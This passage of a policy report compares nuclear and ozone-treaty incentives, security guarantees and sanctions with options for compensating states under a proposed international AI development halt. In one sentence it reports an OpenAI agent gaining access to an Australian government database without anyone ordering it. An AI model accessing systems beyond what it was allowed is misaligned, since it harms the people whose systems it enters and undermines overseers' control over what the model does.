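The reactors fell much further behind. KEDO did not sign the main construction contract until December 1999 and poured the first concrete in August 2002. By then the first reactor could not have started before 2008, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. North Korea was also to repay the cost of the reactors over 20 years without interest, according to Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Nuclear Development Halts "Inter-Korean Light Water Reactor" Project*.

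| Part of the deal | Promised | Delivered | Main spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel oil | 500,000 tons a year | About 3.1 million tons by the end of 2001, and more in 2002 | $403.7 million from the United States, including some of KEDO's running costs |
| Reactors | Two, by 2003 | Site works and foundations | $1.56 billion of a planned $4.6 billion, including $1.13 billion from South Korea |

The oil figure comes from *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin and Nikitin, 2009), and the reactor figures come from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)*.

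Both sides tried to change the terms after the 1994 deal. After North Korea fired a long-range missile over Japan in 1998, Congress cut the oil budget. It then restored the money on condition that the president certify progress on missiles as well as nuclear weapons, although the 1994 text does not mention missiles. North Korea asked for $300 million to let Americans inspect a suspected underground nuclear site. The Americans gained access without paying that sum and found tunnels unsuitable for a reactor. American food aid more than tripled the following year, though officials denied any connection. In 2000 North Korea withdrew about half of its 185 workers from the reactor site because the two sides had not agreed on a contract, and KEDO brought in about 430 workers from Uzbekistan.

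In October 2002 the United States said that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment program. KEDO's board suspended oil deliveries from December and made future shipments depend on North Korea dismantling that program. Within weeks North Korea announced that it would restart its reactor and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT. KEDO ended the reactor project on May 31, 2006, four months before North Korea's first nuclear test. Kerr's *U.S., Allies End North Korea Reactor Project* reports that South Korea agreed to pay the closing costs. North Korea kept about $44.5 million of equipment at the site and claimed compensation from the United States.

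In a 38 North article, the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis argues that the Agreed Framework was a good deal, though critics call it a failure because North Korea cheated and built nuclear weapons. North Korea's plutonium production stopped for eight years. Lewis thinks it made no sense to respond to secret enrichment by releasing the country from its promise not to make plutonium. After the release, North Korea's plutonium stockpile grew to more than 60 kilograms.

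Lewis argues persuasively that payments to North Korea helped limit its plutonium work, where inspectors could watch every reactor named in the agreement. The payments did much less to stop activities that nobody was watching, and they did not end North Korea's interest in a bomb. Similar payments under an AI agreement would probably stop work at declared data centers, but a state could still train a model on a hidden cluster.

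The United States later paid for much the same restraint again. In 2007 it and other countries began sending oil in return for North Korea disabling its plutonium plants. By 2009 the United States had spent $146 million on the oil and $20 million on disabling the plants, according to Manyin and Nikitin. North Korea then expelled the inspectors again and restarted the plants. A state that keeps the ability to resume a program can be paid more than once to freeze it.

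### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has a much better record. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries had caused little of the damage, but they expected to need cheap refrigeration as they grew richer. Joining meant mainly giving up future use of these chemicals, just as most states with small AI sectors would mainly give up future use of AI. China and India stayed out until richer members agreed in 1990 to help pay.

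The Montreal Protocol offers developing countries more time and money, and restricts trade with countries that don't join. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person could delay each step by ten years. Rich countries stopped producing CFCs for most uses in 1996, and developing countries stopped in 2010. Members banned imports of the chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and exports to them in 1993, so a country outside the treaty would lose customers and suppliers.

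The third part is the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the agreed extra cost of complying. According to Verdier, the fund made joining nearly free, and the trade ban raised the penalty for staying out. The ban mattered because repayment alone would have left a country indifferent to joining. Every UN member had joined by 2009.

By 2025 the Multilateral Fund had approved $4.49 billion and paid out $3.90 billion, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. It had supported projects in 144 countries and helped eliminate about 510,000 tons of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by the damage each does to ozone. Members have phased out 99.5% of these substances, the treaty's Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026. The fund was only part of the reason, since chemical companies also wanted to sell the substitutes they had developed.

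The Multilateral Fund's rules for claiming money address several problems raised by the four kinds of payment. They now cover HFCs, coolants that replaced CFCs but are powerful greenhouse gases. According to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025), a country that closes a chemical plant can claim compensation for lost profit, displaced workers and dismantling. Production capacity added after a fixed date, 2020 for most countries, does not qualify, so nobody can build a factory in order to be paid to close it. Countries must report on each instalment before they receive the next, and must promise to meet their first reduction target without asking for more money.

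Compensation did not stop all cheating under the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 scientists reported that air measurements showed emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. Later studies traced much of the increase to eastern China, even though the protocol's fund had already paid China to close its CFC industry. Emissions fell again after the authorities acted. No equivalent measurement would detect a secret AI training run from another continent.

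Donors have also become less generous. Their three-year budget rose from $160 million in 1991–93 to $965 million in 2024–26, according to the Multilateral Fund. For 2027–29, the treaty's expert panel estimated that $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion would be needed, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). But in November governments agreed on $695 million, only $360 million of it new money. Developing countries that accepted the newer limits expecting full compensation may have to do more work with less funding.

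### Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave some 850 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon, if other countries paid about half of the oil's expected earnings. He asked for $3.6 billion over 13 years. The UN Development Programme opened a trust fund for the money in 2010, and contributors were to receive certificates promising a refund if Ecuador drilled.

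By August 2013 the fund had received about $13 million, less than 0.5% of the target. Correa cancelled the plan, and drilling began in 2016. In a 2023 referendum, 59% of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop it, without any such payment from abroad.

Each donor would have paid for a climate benefit that the whole world shared. Some governments worried that other oil producers would demand similar payments. The refund gave donors limited protection, because a future government short of money might have drilled without repaying them. Ecuador also hurt its credibility by preparing to drill while it was asking for money not to.

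The ozone fund mostly paid for a change from one technology to another. Once a factory has new equipment, it has little reason to go back. Ecuador asked to be paid for leaving oil in the ground, and it would have been tempted to drill for as long as the oil had value. Its government estimated in 2013 that the oil was worth about $18 billion, far more than it had asked for.

A ban on training large AI models resembles Ecuador's offer to leave the Yasuní oil in the ground in return for payment, because no substitute exists for a stronger general-purpose model. But donors might be more willing to pay for the ban, because they would be protecting themselves from a danger they had helped to create, and because the United States and China could supply most of the money without waiting for other countries.

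### Incremental cost when the project does not exist

Some costs of an AI agreement would be easy to measure. A government could submit bills for inspections, monitoring equipment or a canceled training run. The operator of a data center that lost its training customers could use its old contracts to show its losses, much as the owner of a chemical plant can show lost profits.

Most states with small AI sectors would have no such records, because the projects they would lose had not started. Any government could announce an ambitious project once money was on offer. A cut-off date like the ozone fund's would prevent that, but it would compensate Switzerland for Apertus and give the Democratic Republic of the Congo almost nothing.

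The ozone fund pays fixed sums to countries that use only small amounts of HFCs to service equipment. The sums range from $135,000 to $360,000, depending on how much a country uses. An AI fund could likewise pay poor countries a fixed amount based on population or income, without estimating what they would have built. The payments would be only roughly fair but hard to manipulate.

A simple calculation shows how much money might be involved. In 2024, India approved about $1.25 billion over five years for its national AI program, or $250 million a year, and set aside about a fifth for developing its own models. The calculation assumes that a hundred smaller states spend an average of $20 million a year each on AI, or $2 billion in total. It also assumes that leading developers together earn $100 billion a year; OpenAI alone reported annualized revenue above $20 billion at the end of 2025.

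| What the payment replaces | Cost per year | Share of developers' assumed revenue |
|---|---|---|
| India's model-building budget | $50 million | 0.05% |
| India's whole AI budget | $250 million | 0.25% |
| The AI budgets of 100 smaller states | $2 billion | 2% |

If revenue were half as high, these shares would double, but leading developers or their governments could still afford to replace every budget in the table. Some developers have been operating at a loss despite their revenue, but a halt would save them the cost of large training runs.

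A project's budget is a poor measure of what a country loses by cancelling it. If India cancels a $50 million project, it saves the $50 million, so its loss is the project's value minus its cost. If the project would have been worth $80 million, India loses $30 million, and a $50 million payment more than covers the loss. If it would have been worth $500 million, India loses $450 million, and the same payment covers only a ninth of the loss.

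Compensation for slower growth would cost far more. Sub-Saharan Africa produces about $2 trillion a year, so the IMF's estimated 4% gain from AI would be worth about $80 billion a year once it arrived. If a halt prevented just a tenth of that gain, full compensation for this region alone would be $8 billion a year, or 8% of the developers' assumed revenue. A government that believed the World Bank's much larger forecast would ask for many times more.

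### Sharing AI's profits

Most existing proposals for sharing the earnings from AI aim to spread wealth, and few tie the money to restraint. Under the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and others proposed in 2019, an AI company promises to donate part of its profits above a very high threshold. That threshold might be a noticeable fraction of the world's economic output. The company gives up little at the time because such profits still seem remote when it makes the promise.

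If the threshold were 1% of world output, a company would have to make more than $1 trillion a year in profit before it paid anything. That is over ten times the revenue assumed above for all the leading developers combined. A halt would make such profits even less likely, so small states would probably receive nothing from the clause under the strictest agreement, when their claim to compensation would be strongest.

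Voluntary promises have also been unreliable. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and reserved anything above the cap for its nonprofit parent, but removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets it weigh the public good against shareholders' interests but does not require it to give away profits. Dennis and colleagues think companies would be more likely to keep promises that were legally binding from the start.

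Governments could instead tax AI profits and increase foreign aid, but only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. Alternatively, a public body could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. The fund would gain value as the industry grew, which would insure poorer countries against being left behind, but it would lose value if limits on AI reduced the companies' profits.

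A global fund could combine money from companies and leading states and pay it either to governments or directly to their citizens. Direct payments would be harder for officials to misuse, but a treaty needs a government's consent, and a government may not value money it cannot control.

The United Nations has worked on a fund for AI capacity in developing countries that would not require them to limit their own AI development. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted in September 2024, UN members asked the secretary-general, António Guterres, for ways to finance training, data and computing power in these countries. In February 2026 he was still seeking money for the fund. His target was $3 billion, two-thirds of what the ozone fund approved in its first 35 years. Contributions would be voluntary, as they were for the Yasuní fund and KEDO.

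### What money cannot replace

Many governments objected to limits because they did not want to depend on foreign technology, and cash does little to reduce that dependence. India could spend its compensation on language data, applications or access to several foreign models. Under the MIRI draft, it could not use the money to train its own model above the ceiling, though its government claims the right to do so.

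It is even harder to compensate a state with money for a loss of security. Pakistan would worry about a rival's AI however much it was paid, and it might spend the money on other weapons. Besides reactors and oil, North Korea wanted normal relations with the United States and a promise that it would not be attacked with nuclear weapons. Ukraine sought security assurances in addition to American aid for dismantling its Soviet missiles.

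Cash would probably work best with poor states that have no AI program and no dangerous rival, but limits on their AI development are also the least urgent. Cash would have the least influence on rich states with large models of their own, such as Switzerland and the UAE, because they do not need the money.

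## Security guarantees

A government that wants a weapon because it fears a neighbor may accept protection instead. The United States has relied heavily on this exchange to keep its allies from building nuclear weapons. It could also suit countries such as Pakistan, which object to limits on AI more because of their rivals than because of money.

### Promises to defend, not to attack and to consult

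A promise to defend commits the guarantor to help if someone else attacks the recipient. NATO's members treat an attack on one as an attack on all, although each decides what help to send. A promise not to attack requires only the guarantor's restraint. It is most useful when it comes from the country the recipient fears, but the recipient has little reason to trust that country's word. A promise to consult commits the parties only to talk.

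A state may doubt even a promise to defend it. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, points out that no world government can enforce such a promise and that its written terms are often vague. He argues that allies therefore judge a guarantee largely by the troops the guarantor stations near them. The guarantor and the ally may also each fear that the other will start a war and drag it in. *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* suggests that this fear may lead a threatened state to refuse some kinds of protection, such as foreign nuclear weapons on its soil.

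### How protection can replace a weapon

Debs and Monteiro argue in *Nuclear Politics* (2016) that a state wants nuclear weapons only if the gain in security outweighs the cost. An ally that reliably protects all the state's security interests removes that gain.

In Verdier's model, protection reduces what a state gains by arming, so the state needs a smaller payment to join. The middle state in the earlier example gained 5 by arming and needed a payment of 2. Suppose that protection would cut its gain to 1 if the state were sure of receiving it, but the state thinks there is only an even chance that the guarantor would keep its word. Its expected gain is then 3, and it joins without payment. If it puts the chance at one in four, its expected gain is 4 and it still needs a payment of 1.

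Protection can also help a state acquire nuclear weapons, because enemies are less likely to attack its nuclear program if a great power might retaliate. Debs and Monteiro find that no weak state has ever acquired nuclear weapons without such an ally. An unreliable guarantee can therefore be worse than none if it protects a program from attack without removing the state's reason for pursuing it.

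### Norway and Sweden

Norway bordered the Soviet Union and had a civilian nuclear industry from the 1940s. Its military leaders briefly considered a bomb, but the defense establishment thought it cheaper to rely on American nuclear weapons, according to Lanoszka. Norway helped found NATO in 1949 but never hosted American bases, and in 1957 its prime minister ruled out nuclear weapons on Norwegian soil.

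Neighboring Sweden stayed neutral and kept its nuclear option open for longer. It began military nuclear research in 1945 and did not formally renounce nuclear weapons until it signed the NPT in 1968.

The contrast fits the idea that protection replaces weapons, but the two countries differed in other ways. Norway was still relatively poor in the 1940s, and a Soviet army advancing on its cities from the north would have had to cross difficult terrain and fight Sweden too. Sweden was also not entirely on its own. Debs and Monteiro class it as a "loose ally", and *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) includes it among the countries that the United States coerced or persuaded to stop. Sweden gave up its program without a formal guarantee, so a promise to defend is not always necessary.

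### South Korea's reprocessing plant

South Korea tried to build a nuclear bomb even though it had a defense treaty with the United States and American troops and nuclear weapons on its territory. In 1970 President Nixon decided to withdraw one of the two American infantry divisions in the country, which cut the number of troops from 61,000 to about 40,000. South Korean leaders had believed that sending soldiers to Vietnam would prevent a withdrawal. Vice President Spiro Agnew made things worse by saying that all American troops would leave within five years.

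South Korea started a nuclear weapons program in 1972. By 1974 it had contracted a French company to design a reprocessing plant. The number of American nuclear weapons in the country had not fallen, which supports Lanoszka's view that troops matter more to an ally than nuclear weapons do.

American officials discovered South Korea's nuclear weapons program in late 1974 and threatened to stop Export-Import Bank financing for the country's second power reactor, Kori 2. The threat was serious because imports had grown from under 10% of South Korea's energy in 1960 to more than 50% by the early 1970s. President Gerald Ford also assured President Park Chung-hee that American troops would stay, and his administration resisted Pentagon plans to change their deployment. The United States also pressed France, which withdrew from its deal to sell South Korea a reprocessing plant.

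Lind and Press (2025) describe South Korea as trading the program for American security assurances under heavy pressure. Lanoszka gives more weight to South Korea's dependence on American reactors and finance. He found no document in which the United States clearly threatened to end the alliance. Such a threat could have backfired, because South Korea had started the program out of fear of being abandoned. Threatening to block the reactor put pressure on South Korea without making it feel less safe.

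The settlement soon came under strain. In May 1977 President Jimmy Carter ordered the withdrawal of all American troops by 1982. Park's government had already set up a new institute for nuclear fuel research after Carter's election, and its foreign minister hinted that South Korea might make its own decision about the bomb. Carter later dropped the plan, but South Korean scientists broke inspection rules by doing plutonium research in the early 1980s.

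The United States is still adding to its security guarantee to South Korea. In the Washington Declaration of April 2023, it agreed to consult Seoul more on nuclear matters and to send major weapons systems to the region more visibly. South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build nuclear weapons. Anderson and colleagues see this as the United States having to offer more for the same restraint.

### What the statistics can show

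In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2013) found that guarantees make states significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons. They compared many countries statistically and also traced South Korea's nuclear decisions over roughly two decades, ending in the mid-1980s. Verdier similarly found that countries with a superpower's guarantee ratified the NPT sooner.

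On a simple count, however, security guarantees do not seem to stop states from considering nuclear weapons. Lanoszka notes that about thirty states have at least considered them, and that more than half of those states were aligned with the United States. By the 1970s, five of fourteen NATO allies had considered the bomb, compared with one of seven members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact.

The two results are compatible because the United States often protects countries in danger, and those countries have more reason than others to want a bomb. A guarantee might halve such a country's interest in a bomb and still leave it higher than that of a safe country with no guarantee. As with the studies of civilian nuclear assistance, statistical adjustments cannot fully correct for this difference. The results could also be biased in the other direction if the United States prefers to protect governments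 it already trusts not to build weapons.

A weapons program can also lead to a guarantee. Phillips argues in *Securing guarantees* that nuclear proliferation can strengthen a great power's commitment. South Korea received firmer promises about American troops after it started its nuclear program. In the data, a case like this can look as if the guarantee failed to prevent the program, when the program helped to win the guarantee.

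LSE (2014) concludes that public alliance commitments prevent attacks better than nuclear weapons stationed abroad. This is encouraging for an AI agreement, since a treaty can contain a public commitment. But the evidence concerns alliances with nuclear powers, and few leaders would offer a small state a full alliance in return for limits on AI.

### Ukraine's settlement

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011) reports that it had about 1,900 strategic warheads, more than Britain, France and China had combined, and about 2,500 smaller tactical ones. The strategic force included 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 bombers.

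Ukraine had only partial control of these weapons. Its forces maintained the missiles, but both governments said a launch needed orders from Russian headquarters and the Ukrainian president. In autumn 1993 American officials learned that Ukrainian troops alone were guarding the stored warheads. Russia had removed the firing devices from them, but American officials thought Ukraine might be able to gain independent control of the missiles.

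Soon after independence, Ukrainian officials secretly reviewed the option of keeping the country's nuclear arsenal and found that many warheads and missiles would wear out by the end of the 1990s. Replacing them would have cost billions of dollars and damaged relations with the United States and Europe. Ukraine did not publish the review, perhaps because doing so would have weakened its bargaining position.

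Russia had removed all but a disputed part of the tactical weapons by May 1992, before Ukraine had secured any payment for them. A separate deal with Russia on the strategic warheads collapsed in September 1993. That November the Ukrainian parliament demanded compensation and security guarantees, and suggested that Ukraine had to eliminate only 42% of the strategic warheads. The United States then helped negotiate a settlement, which the three presidents signed in Moscow on January 14, 1994.

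| Ukraine's demand | What it obtained | Who provided it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for the uranium in its strategic warheads | Fuel for its power reactors, starting with 100 tons of low-enriched uranium within ten months | Russia |
| Payment for the uranium in the tactical warheads | A write-off of debt, promised in a private letter | Russia |
| Help with the cost of dismantling missiles, silos and bombers | At least $175 million | United States |
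| Security | Assurances about its borders and the use of force | Russia, United States, Britain |

Russia could not afford to start making the fuel for Ukraine, so the United States paid it $60 million in advance for uranium that Russia was already due to sell to the Americans. Russian and Ukrainian officials agreed on delivery schedules and the debt write-off in February 1994, according to Middle East Transparent. Russia shipped the fuel while Ukraine shipped the warheads, so either side could stop if the other did. At least 200 warheads were due in the first ten months. Ukraine had sent its last warhead to Russia by June 1, 1996.

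The security promises were much weaker. Ukraine proposed a treaty with guarantees, but American officials refused. According to The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief*, the United States never seriously offered to defend Ukraine's territory. Ukrainian and Russian use one word for both "guarantee" and "assurance", so American diplomats put on record that the word meant only "assurance" in this agreement.

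The United States, Russia and Britain gave the assurances in Budapest on December 5, 1994, when Ukraine joined the NPT. In the *Memorandum on Security Assurances* (1994), they made these promises:

- They would respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders.
- They would not threaten or use force against it, except in self-defense or as the UN Charter allows.
- They would not use economic pressure to make it give up its sovereign rights.
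- They would not use nuclear weapons against it, unless it joined a nuclear power in attacking them or their allies.
- They would seek help for it from the UN Security Council if someone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons.
- They would consult if a question arose about these commitments.

The memorandum did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. Russia could also veto any action by the Security Council.

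Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. *The Budapest Memorandum* (Budjeryn, 2014), written as the first attack began, asked what the assurances were worth and how anyone could enforce them. Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Trashes US-Russian-British Memorandum on Ukraine* argues that the memorandum was not legally binding and mostly repeated duties that Russia already had under binding treaties. Russia broke those treaties too, so stronger legal wording would probably not have helped. Jamestown also claims that Ukraine could not call for consultations, but the memorandum names Ukraine among the countries that will consult. The United States and Britain later sent weapons, which the memorandum did not require, but did not send troops to fight.

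Ukraine received the main material benefits while it still had warheads to withhold, but the promise not to attack it had to last long after the warheads were gone. A state that merely stopped training AI models would keep some leverage, because it could start again if others broke their promises. The MIRI draft would remove much of that leverage by requiring a state to give up its large chip clusters before it withdraws.

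Other governments have drawn lessons from Ukraine's experience, and from foreign attacks on Libya and Iran after both accepted nuclear limits. Japan Up Close's *Nuclear Weapons, Military Alliances, and the Fall-Out of the Russo-Ukrainian War* predicted that even American treaty allies would examine their guarantees more closely. By March 2026, according to Dalton (2026), some officials and analysts in Seoul, Tokyo and Warsaw were again discussing the merits of having their own nuclear weapons.

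### What a state without advanced AI would need protection from

A rival with better military AI could attack a state with a small AI sector, and governments or criminals could use AI to break into its computer systems. A leading AI state could use its advantage to force concessions from it. An AI system could also cause harm abroad without anyone ordering it to, as when an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government database.

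Existing alliances could provide some of these guarantees. NATO has said since 2014 that a cyberattack can trigger its promise of mutual defense. But the allies would first have to establish who was responsible, and they might not go to war over stolen data or a short power cut. Most states with small AI sectors have no such alliance, and offering them one could alarm their neighbors. A promise to defend Pakistan, for instance, would make India less willing to accept limits.

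Defensive cyber tools would be easier to offer. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital or power company fix them, but it can also help an attacker. The supplier could keep the model and send only the repairs. But the supplier would need access to a country's systems to find their flaws, and the government might suspect spying. An international body with staff from several countries could run the service instead.

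Shared warnings would cost even less. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments agreed on a convention that requires countries to notify others of nuclear accidents that could send radiation across borders. The planned American-Chinese channel for AI incidents could pass warnings to every member of an agreement, giving small states time to disconnect vulnerable systems. The main difficulty would be getting a government to report an incident that involved its own military or a major company.

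Leading states could also promise not to use their AI against other members' power grids, hospitals or elections, and not to give offensive tools to those members' rivals. Such a promise would have the same weakness as the Budapest Memorandum, and a breach would be harder to prove than an invasion.

### Guarantees built into chips

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explores a way to make such promises more reliable. Each AI chip would have an extra processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could prove to other countries what the chip had been doing, or stop it from doing forbidden work.

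If the processor only provides proof, its owner can stop cooperating at any moment. If it enforces rules, changing them could require digital signatures from all or most members of the agreement, so no government could cancel its promise overnight. A country with its own chip factories could still make unrestricted chips, but this would take time. That delay, which Russia's promise to Ukraine lacked, would give the other members a chance to respond.

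Small states would have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply overlapping parts, so that neither could secretly control the chips. Other countries could then trust the design as long as the blocs did not work together against them. A small state might find this hard to accept in an agreement led jointly by the United States and China, because it would fear that the two were cooperating against it.

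Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished chips. If they test one in 1,000, the chance of catching at least one of n altered chips is 1 − 0.999^n, or 63% for 1,000 altered chips and 95% for 3,000. Sampling would reveal a large attempt to cheat, but it would almost always miss a single altered chip, which might be enough to steal a powerful model.

Aarne and Petrie describe two guarantees that such chips could help to provide. One is a balance-of-power guarantee, which keeps any country from getting too far ahead. It could limit training compute, require leaders to share their best models, or let each bloc switch off much of the other's computing power. The MIRI draft's ceiling on training compute is one such guarantee, so the leaders' compliance alone would give a small state some security. Better algorithms could still increase a leader's advantage under a compute limit.

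A sovereignty guarantee lets the leading AI country keep advancing but commits it not to threaten other countries' security. The leader might promise not to develop technology that would make other countries' nuclear weapons useless, such as highly advanced missile defense. This would protect nuclear powers and their allies, but do little for most states with small AI sectors. A promise not to deploy powerful new non-nuclear weapons for attack would protect all countries, but it would be very hard to verify, since a drone's control chip can hardly detect whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs.

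Aarne and Petrie argue that leading states would "vastly prefer" to promise respect for other countries' sovereignty, because they could keep most of the benefits of further AI development. Lagging states have good reason to want limits on the leaders' advantage instead, because a leader that developed an unforeseen weapon years later might be too far ahead for them to enforce its promise. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect lagging states to press for a balance-of-power guarantee early, while they still have military and economic leverage. Most small states have little such leverage, so they would probably need the support of a stronger country that was also behind in AI.

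## Exclusion and penalties for states that stay out

A coalition can make joining an agreement more attractive by offering technology, money and protection, and it can also make staying out worse. In Verdier's model, each unit added to the penalty for staying out reduces the payment a state needs to join by one unit. If the penalty in the earlier example rose from 1 to 3, the middle state would join without payment and the high-cost state would need a payment of 7 instead of 9.

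Threats can look cheap because a coalition spends the most on penalties when states refuse to join, but the most on payments when states agree. Suppose ten states would each join for a payment of 2 units, and punishing a state costs the coalition 5 units in lost trade and enforcement. Paying all ten costs 20 units. Threatening them costs nothing if they all give in, but if four refuse, punishing them also costs 20 units and those four remain outside the coalition.

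Even when a threat succeeds, the coalition has to watch every state that remains outside. MIRI expects this burden to make small countries in particular hesitate to join, because monitoring is expensive relative to their economies and they have little intelligence capacity of their own. Governments that fear a penalty also prepare for it by stockpiling goods or finding other suppliers, which weakens the threat over time.

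### Nuclear suppliers after 1974

The NPT already required members to make their nuclear exports subject to inspection, but this rule covered only the exported goods. A buyer outside the treaty could admit inspectors to an imported reactor and run a secret plant elsewhere.

After India's nuclear test, seven suppliers began meeting in London in 1975. They included France, which had not joined the NPT, and the Soviet Union. The group grew and in 1978 published common guidelines. Buyers had to promise not to use imports for any nuclear explosive, and sellers were to show restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants. The suppliers could not agree to demand inspection of a buyer's whole nuclear program. The United States and Canada demanded it on their own, but France and West Germany did not want to lose the sales.

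The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a stricter export rule in 1992, after inspectors in Iraq uncovered a weapons program that had bought much of its equipment abroad. From then on, a state without nuclear weapons that kept any nuclear plant closed to the IAEA could buy very few nuclear goods from the group's members.

While largely shut out of the world nuclear market, India built its own reactors, though slowly and often with too little uranium. In September 2008 the United States persuaded the suppliers to exempt India from the rule, and it gained access to the market without joining the NPT or giving up its weapons. China later sold more reactors to Pakistan, which still did not meet the rule, and argued that an older agreement covered the sale. India could outlast its exclusion because it had a large market and the United States wanted it as a partner, so a small state could hardly count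 on the same treatment.

### American sanctions on Pakistan

The Symington Amendment of 1976 bars American aid to a country that trades in enrichment technology without accepting full inspections. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan under this law in April 1979, after learning of an enrichment plant at Kahuta. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, and Washington needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress allowed a six-year waiver, and the United States agreed to give Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid.

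The Pressler Amendment of 1985 allowed US aid to Pakistan to continue only if the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush made the certification through 1989. In October 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, Bush declined to certify. The United States stopped most aid and held back fighter aircraft that Pakistan had already paid for. By then Pakistan could probably build a bomb, and it tested several in May 1998, about two weeks after India did.

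The United States suspended the penalty when enforcing it would have hurt its other interests, and restored it once there was little left to prevent. A steadier policy might still have failed, because Pakistan feared India more than it feared losing American aid. But the waiver let Pakistan receive aid while enriching uranium for most of a decade. Leading AI states could be similarly tempted to waive penalties if an important ally broke the limits.

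### Comparing sanctions with rewards

In *Nuclear Bargaining*, Reardon (2010) compared American attempts to stop weapons programs in North Korea, South Korea and Libya. He argues that both rewards and sanctions work by strengthening politicians in the target state who already favor compliance. Rewards worked in all three countries, but sanctions succeeded only in South Korea, an American ally. In North Korea and Libya, threats and sanctions led to escalation.

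The comparison probably overstates how well rewards work. It counts the Agreed Framework as a success, although that deal collapsed after eight years. Much of what Libya gained by giving up its weapons programs in 2003 was relief from American sanctions that had been in place for about two decades. A government can offer that reward only if it has imposed sanctions first.

Petrovics's *The Right Tool for the Job* uses a much larger sample, covering states with nuclear weapons programs from 1945 to 2012 and ten policies that other governments used toward them. For each year, it records whether a state then closed or reduced its enrichment and reprocessing plants, expanded them, or left them unchanged. The table shows how often each result followed some of these policies.

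| Policy | Cut back (without policy → with policy) | Expanded (without policy → with policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions over the nuclear program | 9.1% → 6.3% | 14.4% → 16.3% |
| Military threat | 8.1% → 7.7% | 14.4% → 23.1% |
| Civilian nuclear agreement | 5.1% → 12.2% | 14.1% → 15.5% |
| Limited defense agreement | 6.3% → 13.7% | 14.9% → 14.1% |
| Foreign aid | 9.2% → 5.9% | 15.7% → 12.7% |

The figure for military threats is based on only 26 cases, six of which ended in expansion. After adjusting for the other policies and the period, Petrovics found that a civilian nuclear agreement raised the odds of cutting back by about 80%. Sanctions had no statistically significant effect in either direction, so the adjusted results do not support Petrovics's suggestion that they may be worse than doing nothing.

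Governments also tend to sanction the most determined states and sign nuclear agreements with those they trust, which would make sanctions look less effective than they are. Another problem is that the study's list of programs includes those of the five established nuclear powers. These five states account for more than half of the years in which any listed state cut back, and some of those years may reflect only the closing of surplus plants.

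Both studies look at states that had already started a weapons program. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that sanctions work mainly by deterring states from starting one. He found that since the late 1970s, when new American laws made sanctions a credible threat, states that depend heavily on the United States have been less likely to start weapons programs. The states that still did so were mostly isolated regimes with little to lose.

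Looking only at sanctions that were imposed hides the effect of the threat. Suppose 20 governments want a weapon, and 15 give up the idea because they fear sanctions. The other five go ahead, suffer sanctions and keep building. Sanctions failed in all five cases where they were imposed, but the threat of them deterred three-quarters of the governments.

Most states with small AI sectors resemble the 15. They have not started a large training program and they rely on foreign trade, so a credible threat of exclusion or penalties could keep many of them from starting one. The threat would probably have less effect on a government that already had a national model and a strong reason to keep developing it.

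### Denying chips and disrupting projects

The MIRI draft restricts sales of AI chips to outsiders and would normally bar members from selling them chipmaking equipment. Members could sell them other chips made with a 28-nanometer or newer process only if the agreement's technical body authorized the sale. Manufacturers have used such processes for about 15 years, and the chips are in phones, laptops and many cars. The technical body might approve these sales routinely, but it could also block them.

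Outside states could still rent monitored chips in member countries. Scher and colleagues mention that members could also end these rentals and block access to AI models. MIRI also proposes banning imports of AI services from outside and restricting raw materials for the AI supply chain. Members' citizens could not legally fund, teach or carry out forbidden research anywhere. The coalition would pay for safer research jobs for former AI developers, making these developers more expensive for outside states to hire.

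The chip ban depends on the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which control the main steps in production, and on China, which has its own growing chip industry. The UAE and Saudi Arabia would be among the most exposed, because they are building large data centers with imported chips. A poor country without data centers would lose little at first, unless the technical body also restricted ordinary chips.

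If a state kept pursuing a forbidden project, members would first impose sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans, and appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, or at once in an emergency, a member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its hardware. The attacking member would need credible evidence and would have to state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. It could use no more force than necessary, and could not annex territory or overthrow the government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

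The draft presumes that any unauthorized training above its limits aims at superintelligence, which makes these powers much broader than they first appear. A non-party that repeated Switzerland's Apertus training run, which cost perhaps $30 million, could face an attack if sanctions failed to stop it. The Executive Council would review the attack, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

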